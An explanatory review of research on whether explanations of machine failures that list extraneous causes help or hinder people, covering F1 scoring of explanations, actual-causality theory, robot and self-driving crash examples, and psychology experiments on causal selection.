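# Do explanations that name too many causes help or hinder people judging machine failures?

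## What it means for an explanation to name too many causes

A machine failure is an action or output of an automated system that is wrong or that its user did not want. People often work out what went wrong with the help of an explanation from an engineer or the system. The explanation may name the factor that produced the failure along with others that played no part in it. Research on whether these extra factors help or hinder the reader comes from robotics, software engineering and the psychology of explanation, but few studies have directly varied the number of causes.

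Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, study how to explain failed grasps to people with no training in robotics. In one of their examples, a household robot cannot pick up a credit card because a newspaper is lying on it. Their software turns the robot's camera view into a scene graph, a network that links objects by relations such as "underneath" or "close to". In its simplest version, the software lists every relation involving the card in one sentence that begins "The robot could not pick up the credit card because". Such sentences easily grow long, since an average image in the study contained 13 objects and about 30 spatial relations, or four or five relations per object.

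Suppose the sentence lists five facts: the card is underneath the newspaper, on the desk, near a lamp, close to a mug and in front of a laptop. All five accurately describe where the card is, but only the newspaper stopped the robot.

### Precision, recall and F1

A candidate cause is anything that an explanation offers as a possible cause of the failure, whether or not it is one. A true cause is a factor that made a difference to whether the failure happened. Lifting the newspaper would let the robot take the card, but moving the lamp would not, so the newspaper is a true cause and the lamp is an extraneous one.

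Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval (the study of search systems), can describe how well the causes an explanation names match the true causes. Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* defines precision as the fraction of returned documents that are relevant, and recall as the fraction of relevant documents that are returned. For explanations, precision is the share of named causes that are true, and recall is the share of true causes that are named. The credit-card explanation names five causes, one of which is true, so its precision is 1/5. Its recall is 1 because it misses no true cause.

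Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. An explanation that listed every object in the room would have perfect recall, and one that named a single safe suspect would often have perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the credit card this gives 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a list of mostly surplus causes scores low even with perfect recall.

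In a slightly different scene, the robot can push a loose sheet of paper aside, but a paperweight is holding the newspaper down. The failure now has two true causes, since removing either object would let the robot reach the card. An explanation that names only the newspaper has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

The explanation with one cause missing scores twice as high on F1 as the explanation with four causes too many. The formula reduces to twice the number of true causes named, divided by the number of causes named plus the number of true causes. This gives 2/(5 + 1) for the five-fact list and 2/(1 + 2) for the newspaper alone. One extraneous cause therefore lowers the score as much as one missing cause. Statisticians also use weighted versions of the score. If a missing cause counts four times as much as an extraneous one, both explanations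 score 0.56. The formula doesn't determine which weighting suits a human reader.

When a real system fails, an explanation can name many more events than there are true causes. *NetCause* (Chraim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 failures in a cloud provider's network for which engineers had labelled the true causes. The average failure had 5.4 true causes among about 67 recorded faults and operator actions. An explanation that listed every recorded event would include all the true causes, giving it perfect recall, but its precision, the share of listed events that were true causes, would average 9.5%.

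Chraim and colleagues also distinguish two standards of correctness. A diagnosis is weakly correct if it contains at least one true cause, and strongly correct if it matches the set of true causes exactly. The five-fact explanation of the credit card and the explanation that names the newspaper but omits the paperweight are both weakly correct, so an explanation can meet the weak standard despite naming surplus causes or omitting true ones. The *NetCause* evaluation relies mainly on this standard. The benchmarks in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) have the same limitation, because they count an attack with several causes as solved once a method ranks any one of them.

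Papers don't always use "precision" in the textbook sense. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes a tool that ranks the calls between an app and its servers by how likely each is to have caused a fault. Its reported precision is 0.50 for the top suspect, 0.71 for the top three and 0.88 for the top five. If each fault has one offending call, a list of five cannot have a textbook precision above 0.2. The figures seem to be the share of faults for which the offending call appeared in the list, which is closer to recall. Chraim and colleagues adjust precision by dividing the number of true causes in the list by the length of the list or the total number of true causes, whichever is smaller. By that rule, the five-fact list would have a precision of 1.

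### Scoring the explanation and scoring the reader

These measures can also apply to people's answers after they read an explanation. Das and Chernova asked people to select the cause or causes of each failure from a set of options, and computed F1 on the selections. Das, Banerjee and Chernova had scored participants the same way in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021).

A reader's score can differ widely from the explanation's. Someone who reads the five facts about the credit card may see at once that the newspaper is the obstacle and select only that. This answer has an F1 of 1, although the explanation's F1 was 0.33. Another reader who selects the newspaper and the lamp scores 0.67. If most people are like the first reader, extraneous causes do them little harm beyond taking time to read. Researchers need both scores to find this out, but studies often report only the reader's.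 Das and Chernova do not give the precision of their explanations, so their results can show that a shorter list worked better than a longer one, but not how much harm each added cause did.

For failures with several spatial causes at once, they scored participants on recall instead of F1, because they considered missed causes the more important error there. A participant who selected every option would then get full marks, so recall alone cannot show whether a long explanation led people to blame things that had not caused the failure.

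Engineering work on fault diagnosis, by contrast, tends not to test whether a diagnosis helps the people who use it. Chraim and colleagues, for example, compare a ranked list with experts' labels, but no engineer in the evaluation uses the list to repair anything.

### Four kinds of judgement

After a failure, a person may want to do more than name the cause. The robot's owner may also have to choose a repair, such as lifting the newspaper or moving the lamp. Later, the owner may need to predict the next failure. Someone who understands that the robot cannot reach things under other objects will expect trouble with keys under a magazine, while someone who blames the lamp will expect trouble on any desk that has one. The owner also has to decide whether to rely on the robot and send it for the card tomorrow, or to fetch the card in person.

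*Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists evaluations of AI explanations that test whether people can simulate a model's behaviour, detect its errors, make more accurate decisions and rely on its recommendations to the right degree. An explanation that improves one of these may not improve another. Even naming the cause and choosing the repair, which seem closely related, did not always improve together in Das and Chernova's data.

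*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that the outcomes can diverge. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some saw a model that used two features of the apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the formula, with the weight of each feature, while for others the model was a black box. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

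In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although on ordinary apartments most would have done better to follow it. The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen because the model overpriced it. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, so seeing how the model worked made them worse at correcting its mistake. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth.

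Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. They tested this in their fourth experiment by adding a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

This evidence bears on extraneous causes only indirectly, because the formula described a model in general rather than explaining a failure, and the model really used every feature in it. The closest parallel to the credit-card case comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Across the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight features did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating prices. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, so the six additional features in the formula seem to have got in the way, even though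 they were accurate.

Other research on reliance supports this. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that explanations improved people's estimates of whether a stock-price classifier was right, while later work found that they can make people more willing to accept wrong outputs. So a result about one kind of judgement is weak evidence about the other three.

### Two opposed claims

A reader who gets the true cause together with extraneous ones may judge the failure better or worse than a reader who gets a shorter list. The effect may differ for each of the four judgements, and it depends on what the shorter list leaves out.

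Das and Chernova claim that the extra causes in the full list of relations hide the true one, and they built a second version of their software to shorten the list. Research in psychology supports this claim. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, Miller (2018) concludes that people rarely expect a complete account of an event's causes and usually settle on one or two. He also reports experiments in which irrelevant details weakened the effect of relevant ones on people's predictions.

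The opposing claim is that leaving causes out is worse than adding some. Fujiu, Okazaki and colleagues (2025), in *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems*, make this argument about factory breakdowns, where a technician inspects the suggested causes one after another. If the true cause is not on the list, the inspection will not find it, so they treat recall as more important than precision. Chraim and colleagues are less worried about omissions. They argue that one true cause is often enough to trigger the right repair, and that engineers on call typically act on only one or two suspects. One true cause is enough in the case of the newspaper under its paperweight, because clearing away either object frees the card. It would not be enough if two obstacles each blocked the robot's arm, because removing the one that the explanation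 named would leave the robot stuck.

The claims conflict less than they seem to, because the lists serve different purposes. In one of Fujiu and colleagues' tests, a toy-car roof sat crookedly in a robot's gripper, and experts had listed eight possible causes. The software returned eight suggestions. All of them matched the experts' list, but three were repeats, leaving five distinct causes, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/8. These scores measure agreement with a list of possibilities. In an actual breakdown, perhaps one of the five would be at work, so the list's precision as an account of that breakdown would be 1/5, the same as for the credit card. The technician expects most of the suggestions to be wrong and loses some time ruling them out. The robot's owner, who has read five facts presented after the word "because", has no such reason to doubt any of them.

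## When a named cause is extraneous

The lamp beside the credit card and the wrong guesses on a technician's checklist are extraneous causes of different kinds. The lamp was there but had no effect on the robot's grasp. The guesses are possible causes that the technician has not yet checked. An explanation can also state something false, or mention a condition that contributed to the failure but that the reader didn't need to know about. An experiment on one of these four kinds may reveal little about the others.

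### Four kinds of extraneous cause

The simplest kind of extraneous cause is a false claim. The robot's owner might read that a paperweight was holding the newspaper down, though there was no paperweight on the desk. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008) rule out such claims in *Causes and Explanations*. The first condition of their definition of a cause is that the supposed cause and its effect must both have happened.

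Other extraneous causes are true facts that made no difference. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, simulated 20,000 attempts to stack one cube on another, varying the position, the drop height and the cubes' colours. Position and height affected whether the upper cube stayed on, but colour did not. "The upper cube was orange" may be true of a failed attempt without helping to explain it. The surplus spatial relations in Das and Chernova's longer explanations are also of this kind.

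A true but irrelevant fact becomes a false causal claim when it is given as the reason for a failure. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat a "because" sentence as true only if the factor it cites contributed to the outcome. On their account, "the robot could not pick up the card because the lamp is near it" is false, even though the lamp is near the card. If the explanation cited a paperweight that did not exist, the owner could find the error by looking at the desk. Looking for the lamp only confirms that it is there, so the error may be harder to notice.

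A background condition is a real cause that the reader can take for granted. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a lit match, but an investigator rarely mentions the oxygen. Halpern and Pearl let whoever builds the causal model decide which factors to treat as background, and those factors cannot count as causes in that model. They add that oxygen might belong in a model of fires on Mount Everest, where it is scarce.

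What counts as background also depends on what the reader knows. In Part II of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) discuss a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows only about his job needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who knows only about the danger needs to hear about his job.

Naming this kind of surplus cause does not lower an explanation's precision. The owner's request for the credit card is a true cause of the failure, because the robot would not have failed to pick up the card if the owner had never asked for it. An explanation that named the newspaper and the request would therefore have a precision of 1, even though the owner hardly needs reminding of the request. People routinely leave such conditions out of their explanations.

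The last kind is a possible cause that nobody has tested, such as each of the software's suggestions for why the toy-car roof sat crookedly in the gripper. It may be the true cause, so nobody can be sure it is extraneous until someone checks. The explanation's wording matters too. If the gripper turns out to be fine, "Check whether the gripper is worn" can still be sensible advice, but "The roof is crooked because the gripper is worn" is false.

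### "And" lists and "or" lists

If the five facts about the credit card are joined with "and", the explanation means that the newspaper, the desk, the lamp, the mug and the laptop together caused the failure, which is wrong about four of them. If they are joined with "or", it means that at least one of the five caused the failure, which is correct, but the owner still has to find out which.

Adding a sixth item can make a true "and" list false, but it only makes a true "or" list less informative. Halpern and Pearl consider someone who asks why a forest burned and already knows that the only possible causes are a pair of arsonists, lightning and an unattended campfire. This person learns nothing new from an answer that joins all three with "or", but an answer that named only two would rule out the third. They found it artificial that dropping a single item should turn an empty answer into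 an explanation, and they excluded "or" explanations from their theory.

They also argue that no cause has the form "A or B" once all the facts are known. On this view, an "or" list reflects the explainer's uncertainty about the event. Halpern and Pass (2025) have since extended the theory in *Causality Without Causal Models* to allow such causes, noting that philosophers have described cases where they matter.

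Engineers use fault trees to record how causes combine in the world. These diagrams break a system's failure down into the smaller failures that can produce it. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a canal lock, and the operator opens the lock after seeing them on the feed or after a member of the public rings an online bell. The lock stays shut if the power fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. The fault tree joins the two failures to act with an AND gate because both are needed to keep the lock shut, and it joins that pair to the power failure with an OR gate because either is enough.

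Suppose that the power is out and the public has missed the fish, but the operator has seen them. Both parts of the explanation "The power failed and nobody rang the bell" are true, but only the power cut kept the lock shut. If the operator had also missed the fish, the two misses together would have been enough to keep the lock shut even with the power on.

A list of causes joined by "and" does not show whether the failure required all of them or whether any one would have been enough. An owner who reads that "a newspaper and a paperweight" stopped the robot cannot tell whether clearing away just one of them will fix the problem.

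### The but-for test

The usual way to tell whether a factor is a cause or extraneous is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes this as the standard "but-for" test in law, under which A caused B if B would not have occurred but for A. By this test, the newspaper is a cause and the lamp is not. Engineers can often run the test directly by deleting an obstacle from a simulator, or a sentence from a language model's prompt, and running the system again.

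The but-for test breaks down when a failure has more causes than were needed to produce it. Suppose a self-driving van enters a lane where two crates stand side by side, either of which would have wrecked it alone. The van hits both at once. If either crate had been missing, the van would still have crashed into the other, so by the but-for test neither crate caused the crash. A report that named both as causes would then have a precision of zero, which is absurd.

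It also fails when one cause acts before another can. If the second crate stood a few metres behind the first, the van would hit only the first. Removing the first crate would not have prevented a crash, because the van would have hit the second instead. Most people would still say that the first crate caused the crash and the second did not.

### Actual causality and minimality

Halpern and Pearl developed their theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event, partly to deal with such cases. They apply the but-for test under imagined changes to the rest of the situation.

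For the crates standing side by side, the method begins with a small model. One variable records whether the left crate is in the lane, another whether the right crate is there, and a third whether the van crashes. An equation connects them:

crash = left crate OR right crate

The left crate is the candidate cause. It meets the first condition because it was in the lane and the van crashed. The next step is to look for a change elsewhere that would make the crash depend on the left crate. Removing the right crate is such a change, because the van would then crash if the left crate were present and get through if it were absent.

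The imagined change must not affect the outcome by itself. It meets this condition because, with the left crate in place, the van crashes whether or not the right one is there. The left crate is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the right one. A traffic cone on the verge is not a cause, because no arrangement of the crates makes the crash depend on it.

The final condition is minimality, which means that no part of the stated cause can be dropped. Without it, "the left crate and the traffic cone" would qualify as a cause, since removing both has the same effect as removing the crate. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a fire starts when someone drops a match and sneezes. Without minimality, any irrelevant detail could pass as part of a cause if it were joined to something relevant. Minimality excludes the cone and the sneeze, but it does not limit how many separate causes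 an explanation may name, so an explanation could still list the oxygen that the fire needed.

Halpern's 2015 version gives the simpler account of the case where one crate is behind the other. It allows an investigator to hold facts fixed only as they actually were. The van never touched the second crate. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first crate, there is no crash, so the first crate is a cause. The same argument fails for the second crate because it would require holding fixed that the van missed the first crate, which is untrue. Halpern and Pass summarize the idea as a but-for test conditional on some fact that really held.

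This stricter version gives a different result for the two crates standing side by side. Since the right crate was there, the investigator may not suppose it was absent while testing the left one. Only removing both crates prevents the crash, so the pair is the cause and each crate is part of it. Halpern sees an advantage in this, because the definition distinguishes failures in which either factor was enough from failures that needed both. He also notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. If parts of causes count as causes, each crate is a true cause under both versions.

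The versions still sometimes disagree. Halpern discusses a light with three switches, each with three positions, that comes on when at least two switches match. In his example, the second and third switches match and the first does not. Under the earlier versions, the first switch is also a cause, because it could have made the difference if the others had been set differently, but under the 2015 version it is not. An explanation that named all three switches would therefore have a precision of 1 under the earlier versions and 2/3 under the 2015 version. When a study scores explanations against a list of true causes, the scores depend on how that list was drawn up.

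### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Two papers on simulated self-driving cars use this theory to explain crashes on tracks with many obstacles. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, look for a sufficient explanation, a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, add the necessary explanation, a minimal set whose removal prevents that crash. "Minimal" means that no obstacle can be dropped from the set.

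Objects are a sufficient explanation if adding them to an empty lane brings back the crash. When two crates stand side by side, either crate alone does this, so each is a sufficient explanation. Objects are a necessary explanation if removing them from the full scene prevents the crash. This takes removing both crates, so the necessary explanation is the pair. The newspaper and the paperweight stopped the robot only in combination, so the pair is the sufficient explanation and each object alone is a necessary one.

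| Scene | Sufficient explanation | Necessary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two crates, either enough to wreck the van | The left crate alone, or the right crate alone | Both crates together |
| Newspaper and paperweight, both needed to stop the robot | Both objects together | The newspaper alone, or the paperweight alone |

Yaacov and colleagues argue that sufficient explanations suit people who want to reproduce a failure, while necessary ones suit people who want to avoid or repair it. An engineer who knows a sufficient set of obstacles can keep them, vary everything else and generate more crashes to study, which is useful when crashes are rare. But the same set can be a poor guide to repair. Someone who learns only that the left crate is enough to wreck the van may clear it away, and the right one may still wreck the van.

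In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together reproduce a crash, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 takes its place, but removing both does. The car hits obstacle 6, so removing that would obviously prevent this collision, which they call "not an interesting explanation". In their experiments, they treat the obstacle that the car hits as immovable, so the software has to find something else to change.

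Shortcuts in the search can introduce extraneous causes into these explanations. Elimelech and colleagues tested a fast method that ranks the obstacles by their apparent influence and adds them one by one until the crash recurs. On tracks with 15 obstacles, one version returned a median of 7.5 obstacles when three were enough. An extra step that discarded the unneeded ones brought the median down to three but raised the median number of simulation runs from 207 to 399.

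Yaacov and colleagues also used necessary explanations to search for small changes to a scene that would avert the crash. In almost every setting, their method found smaller changes than random search or an existing method that learns from past runs. They did not try the same search with sufficient explanations, so their view that these are less suited to repair rests on the definitions. Both papers test algorithms, not readers, so neither shows whether a person would do better with the kind of explanation suited to the task.

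### How far the reader's task decides

Whether a named cause is extraneous depends partly on what the reader is trying to do. In the example with numbered obstacles, an engineer rebuilding the crash from obstacles 3, 5 and 6 doesn't need obstacle 1. Someone clearing the track by removing obstacles 1 and 3 does need to know about obstacle 1, but not obstacle 5.

In one of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's examples, a cube falls from 5 cm and lands 1.5 cm off centre, and their model gives the attempt a 58% chance of success. Either a lower drop or a better-centred one would have raised the chance above the 80% they required. The software names only the height, because it stops at the first adequate change it finds. Knowing about the height is enough to fix this attempt, but predicting which future drops will fail requires knowing about both factors.

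Harding and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a good explanation. They measure an explanation by how much it is likely to improve the outcome of the listener's decision. In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour, Bob, wonders whether to replace his own thatched roof. If thatch and drought were both needed for the fire, both are true causes, but only the thatch bears on Bob's decision. A fire warden deciding when to ban bonfires would need to hear about the drought. In their model, speakers also weigh the effort of producing and understanding a message, so naming a cause that doesn't change the decision adds a little effort with no benefit.

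A false claim seems to be an exception, because it is extraneous for every task. Nobody can reproduce a crash with an obstacle that was never on the track, or prevent one by removing that obstacle. A false claim may still lead to the right repair by luck. If an owner reads that a magazine is covering the card when it is actually a newspaper, they will look, find the newspaper and lift it. The claim helps only because it is close to the truth, which would have helped at least as much.

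The objection also applies to true facts that made no difference. Elimelech and colleagues point out that obstacles the car had not yet seen when it crashed cannot have caused the crash. Someone clearing the track for the next run may still want to know about them, but as a warning about a different failure. Which true causes are worth naming, and whether to list untested possibilities, can depend on the reader's task, but something that played no part in the failure is not a cause for any reader.

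## How people choose causes and what they infer from the choice

When lightning strikes a dry forest and it burns, people say the lightning caused the fire and rarely mention the oxygen. Psychologists call it causal selection when people pick out some of an event's many causes as worth naming. Selection ranks the causes that a test of actual causality would identify. If people select causes in regular ways and expect others to do the same, a reader may assume that the writer chose every cause in an explanation for a reason.

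Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments that found two such regularities. When an outcome needs two causes, people usually favour the less normal one, where "normal" means either frequent or in keeping with a rule. In one scenario, staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but professors may not. A staff member and a professor each take one, leaving the secretary without a pen to take down an important message. People rate the professor's action as more of a cause. When either cause would have been enough by itself, people instead favour the more normal one.

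Oxygen may be a special case because it is always present. Woodward cites experiments in which people did not count such factors as causes at all. He prefers the example of dry leaves, which are common in forests but not always present.

People treat a factor that did nothing differently from a minor cause. Woodward describes work on simulated collisions in which one cause acts before another can, as when a van hits the first of two crates and never reaches the second. People gave the first cause the highest rating and the second zero, regardless of how common each normally was.

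### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, offer a model that accounts for both regularities. In this model, people imagine many other ways the situation could have gone, then judge how strongly the candidate cause correlates with the outcome across those alternatives.

The running example is a game in which Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. Alice wins only if neither ball is black. She draws the green ball and a blue one, and wins.

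In the first step, people favour alternatives that are likely in general and also close to what happened. The model represents this with a number *s*, called the stability parameter. For each ball in an imagined round, there is a probability *s* that the draw comes out as it really did. Otherwise, the model draws again from the box. For an event that really happened, this gives:

chance in an imagined round = s + (1 − s) × ordinary chance

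If *s* is 0.5, Alice draws the green ball in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of imagined rounds and a blue ball in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Out of 1,000 imagined rounds, she therefore draws both colours in 385, only green in 165, only blue in 315 and neither in 135.

The second step measures how strongly drawing each ball correlates with winning. Alice never wins without both balls, but she wins 70% of the rounds in which she draws green and only 55% of those in which she draws blue. The correlation with winning is 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The model therefore favours the green ball, which is the rarer of the two.

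If one coloured ball is enough to win, Alice wins 865 of the same 1,000 rounds, and the correlations change to 0.44 for green and 0.60 for blue. The model now gives blue, the more common event, the higher score, as people do. A plain correlation is enough here because nothing influences both the draw and the result. For other situations, Quillien and Lucas use a more general measure of how much changing a candidate cause would change the outcome.

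They think people select causes this way because it picks out the ones that will matter again. Oxygen is present in countless situations without a fire, so citing it does little to help anyone predict or prevent the next fire. Similarly, the owner's request precedes the robot's successful grasps as well as its failed ones, so it would get a low score. The lamp beside the credit card would score zero, because adding or removing it never changes the result.

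Quillien and Lucas compared the effect size model with people's judgements in nine earlier studies, on subjects ranging from blame within teams to which states won Joe Biden the 2020 election. The model fitted those judgements well, but so did a rival model based on how necessary and how sufficient each cause was. In their new experiments, the effect size model fitted better than the rival. It fitted best with *s* at 0.73, which means the imagined alternatives stayed fairly close to the real event.

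### Combinations as causes

Most research on causal selection has asked people about one cause at a time. In *Plural causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) also asked about combinations, to find out whether people judge "A and B" as a unit or just add up their judgments of A and of B.

In the first experiment, 356 people learned a game with three urns. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 5% from the first urn, 50% from the second and 95% from the third, and two coloured balls were enough to win. Participants then watched a fictional player, John, draw a coloured ball from each urn. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated statements such as "John won because he drew a colored ball from box A", which named one urn, two urns or all three.

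Among the single urns, the 50% urn got the highest ratings, and the other two did not differ reliably. People rated the 50% urn paired with the 95% urn clearly higher than the 50% urn paired with the third urn. If they had simply added or averaged the single ratings, the two pairs should have scored equally. The effect size model predicts the difference when applied to each pair as a single event. Given the urns' odds, 95% of all wins include coloured balls from both the 50% and 95% urns, so drawing that pair is closely associated with winning.

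Naming several causes is therefore not an error in itself, since a combination can be a better explanation than any single cause in it. Participants in this experiment also tended to rate combinations above single causes, more so than the models predicted. The experiment did not settle whether people simply prefer longer explanations.

The second experiment tested that with 311 people and four urns, two with purple balls and two with yellow. John won if he drew both purple balls or both yellow ones. In one round he drew both purple balls and one yellow. The purple balls made him win, and the yellow ball was an extraneous cause because it had no effect without the second yellow one.

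All but 51 of the participants gave the purple pair the highest possible rating, and 171 gave the yellow ball the lowest. Adding the yellow ball to an explanation that named other causes always lowered its rating, and by more than the models predicted. These explanations still rated higher than the yellow ball alone, so people did not dismiss them entirely.

This is one of the most direct results on surplus causes, but the participants knew the rules and could see that the yellow ball was idle. A robot's owner often depends on the explanation to learn whether a cause was idle. The ratings also measure how good people thought an explanation was, not whether it helped them do anything.

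Even adding a genuine cause could lower an explanation's rating. In another round, John drew all four coloured balls, so either colour was enough to win. Explanations that cited two balls of the same colour averaged 7.0, while those that cited one of each colour averaged 4.9. People also preferred the purple pair alone to the purple pair plus a yellow ball. They seem to prefer explanations that describe one route to the outcome over those that combine parts of two.

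The results were different for the losing rounds. When John drew a white ball from every urn, one white ball on the purple side and one on the yellow side were enough to make him lose. Yet explanations that named three white balls averaged 7.4, while those that named two averaged 6.3. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judged the causes as if losing required a white ball from every urn. They compare this to how English speakers take "The boys didn't do their homework" to mean that none of the boys did it.

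This could matter for machine failures, because the participants had learned only what it took to win. A robot's owner, too, probably knows what a successful grasp requires better than all the ways it can fail, and so may prefer a fuller list of causes. However, the result does not show that people prefer explanations with extraneous causes. John would have won if both white balls on either side had been coloured, so every white ball was at least part of a cause.

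### Fewer causes or fewer unexplained causes

John's audience could see every ball he drew, but after a real failure people often have to work out which causes were present. Many studies have found that they then lean towards simpler explanations. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) asked whether an explanation is simpler when it has fewer causes or when it has fewer unexplained causes, which they call root causes.

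They illustrate the difference with Billy, who is tired and losing weight. Perhaps he has insomnia and a poor appetite, which arose separately. Or perhaps he is depressed, and the depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but only one of them is unexplained.

In the first experiment, participants played doctors on an alien planet and chose the most satisfying explanation for a patient's symptoms. Some chose between two diseases that had arisen independently and the same two diseases caused by a third. Others chose between a single disease and the same disease caused by another, so both explanations had one root cause. Only 36 of the 68 recruits passed the reading checks, so the sample was small.

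In all four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer root causes, not fewer causes in total. This preference weakened but did not disappear when people had evidence that a more complex explanation was more likely. It was stronger when the root cause was strongly linked to its effects.

By this measure, a report that a dirty lens made a robot misjudge both the distance and the angle of a card is simpler than one that blames two unrelated faults, even though the first report names more causes. The sentence that lists five facts about the credit card does badly because it offers five unconnected causes. Precision uses a count of named causes, which doesn't capture this difference.

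The preference for simpler explanations can also lead to errors. Pacer and Lombrozo found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what they had observed. In an earlier study by Lombrozo, people who chose such an explanation overestimated how often they had seen the disease it named. An owner who settles on a single cause for a robot's failures might likewise misremember how often that cause was present, and so predict the next failure badly.

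### When people prefer more causes

Other experiments have found that people prefer explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues took explanations from Reddit and gave people either one of two causal mechanisms or both. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that people preferred the explanations with both. In five later experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people's preference for simplicity is weaker when an explanation describes mechanisms, meaning how each cause brings about its effect. An explanation with more causes can include more mechanisms, and so can describe what happened more fully.

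*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* proposes that people use two opposing rules of thumb. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. The preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones.

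*Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, describes experiments with 2,820 people, who preferred simple causes when they had no statistics on how common or reliable the causes were. When they had those figures, the preference often shrank or reversed.

A long list of causes can impress readers or put them off, depending on how it is put together. Five bare facts about where a credit card lies would have little appeal on any of these accounts. Five causes that each come with a plausible mechanism might seem thorough, even if four of them had no effect. None of this shows that the explanation people prefer is more accurate. *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that people sometimes favour the simpler explanation when the complex one is more probable.

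### Inferring and selecting at once

Diagnosing a failure usually means working out what happened while choosing what to mention. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, gave 284 people tasks that required both. In one, a chef on a television show has to complete a dish and impress the panel with it. Participants knew the rules and how often each event usually happened. They saw which dishes the chef had completed and whether the chef passed, but not what the panel thought. They then picked one statement as the explanation.

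On 88% of trials, participants chose something that could have been an actual cause of the result. Among the events they could see, they tended to pick the rarer one, as in earlier work on selection. They chose an event they could not see, such as the panel liking the dessert, 61% of the time. Four of the six statements consistent with the facts concerned unseen events, so that figure is not surprising by itself. The comparison with the researchers' model is more informative, because participants had 1.5 times the model's odds of citing an unseen event.

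The model combined the effect size calculation with inference about the unseen events. Removing the effect size calculation made it match people's choices better, while removing the inference made it match them worse. So the model of selection that did well when people knew all the facts did not fully transfer to a case where they had to infer some of them.

Droop and colleagues suggest that people cite an unseen cause so that the listener doesn't have to infer it. If so, someone explaining the robot's failure would have little reason to mention a lamp that the owner can see. But citing an unseen cause is risky, because the explainer has not checked it and, outside an experiment, rarely knows the rules and probabilities as well as these participants did.

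### What a listener infers from a named cause

These findings support an argument that naming extraneous causes misleads people even when those causes were really present. Its premise is that speakers name the causes that matter. Listeners know this, so they take each named cause to matter. If one of those causes made no difference, the listener falsely believes that it did.

The research on selection supports the first premise, at least for people who know the facts. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021), in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether listeners use this premise. In their main example, a student called Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and she is good at only one. She says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most listeners would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so, because people usually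 name the unlikely cause when an outcome needed two.

The analysis of the first experiment included 154 people. Some watched two billiard balls head for a third, each through a barrier that might stop it. Others saw two employees set off a motion detector on a morning when only one of them was allowed in. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. They then learned that someone called Ben had seen a similar event and named one of the two causes, and they judged whether it was the normal or the abnormal one.

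On a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), the average answer was 85 when the outcome had needed both causes. It was 41 when either would have been enough, a much weaker inference in the other direction. The participants' own choices had the same imbalance. They named the abnormal cause 89% of the time when both causes were necessary and 32% of the time when either was enough.

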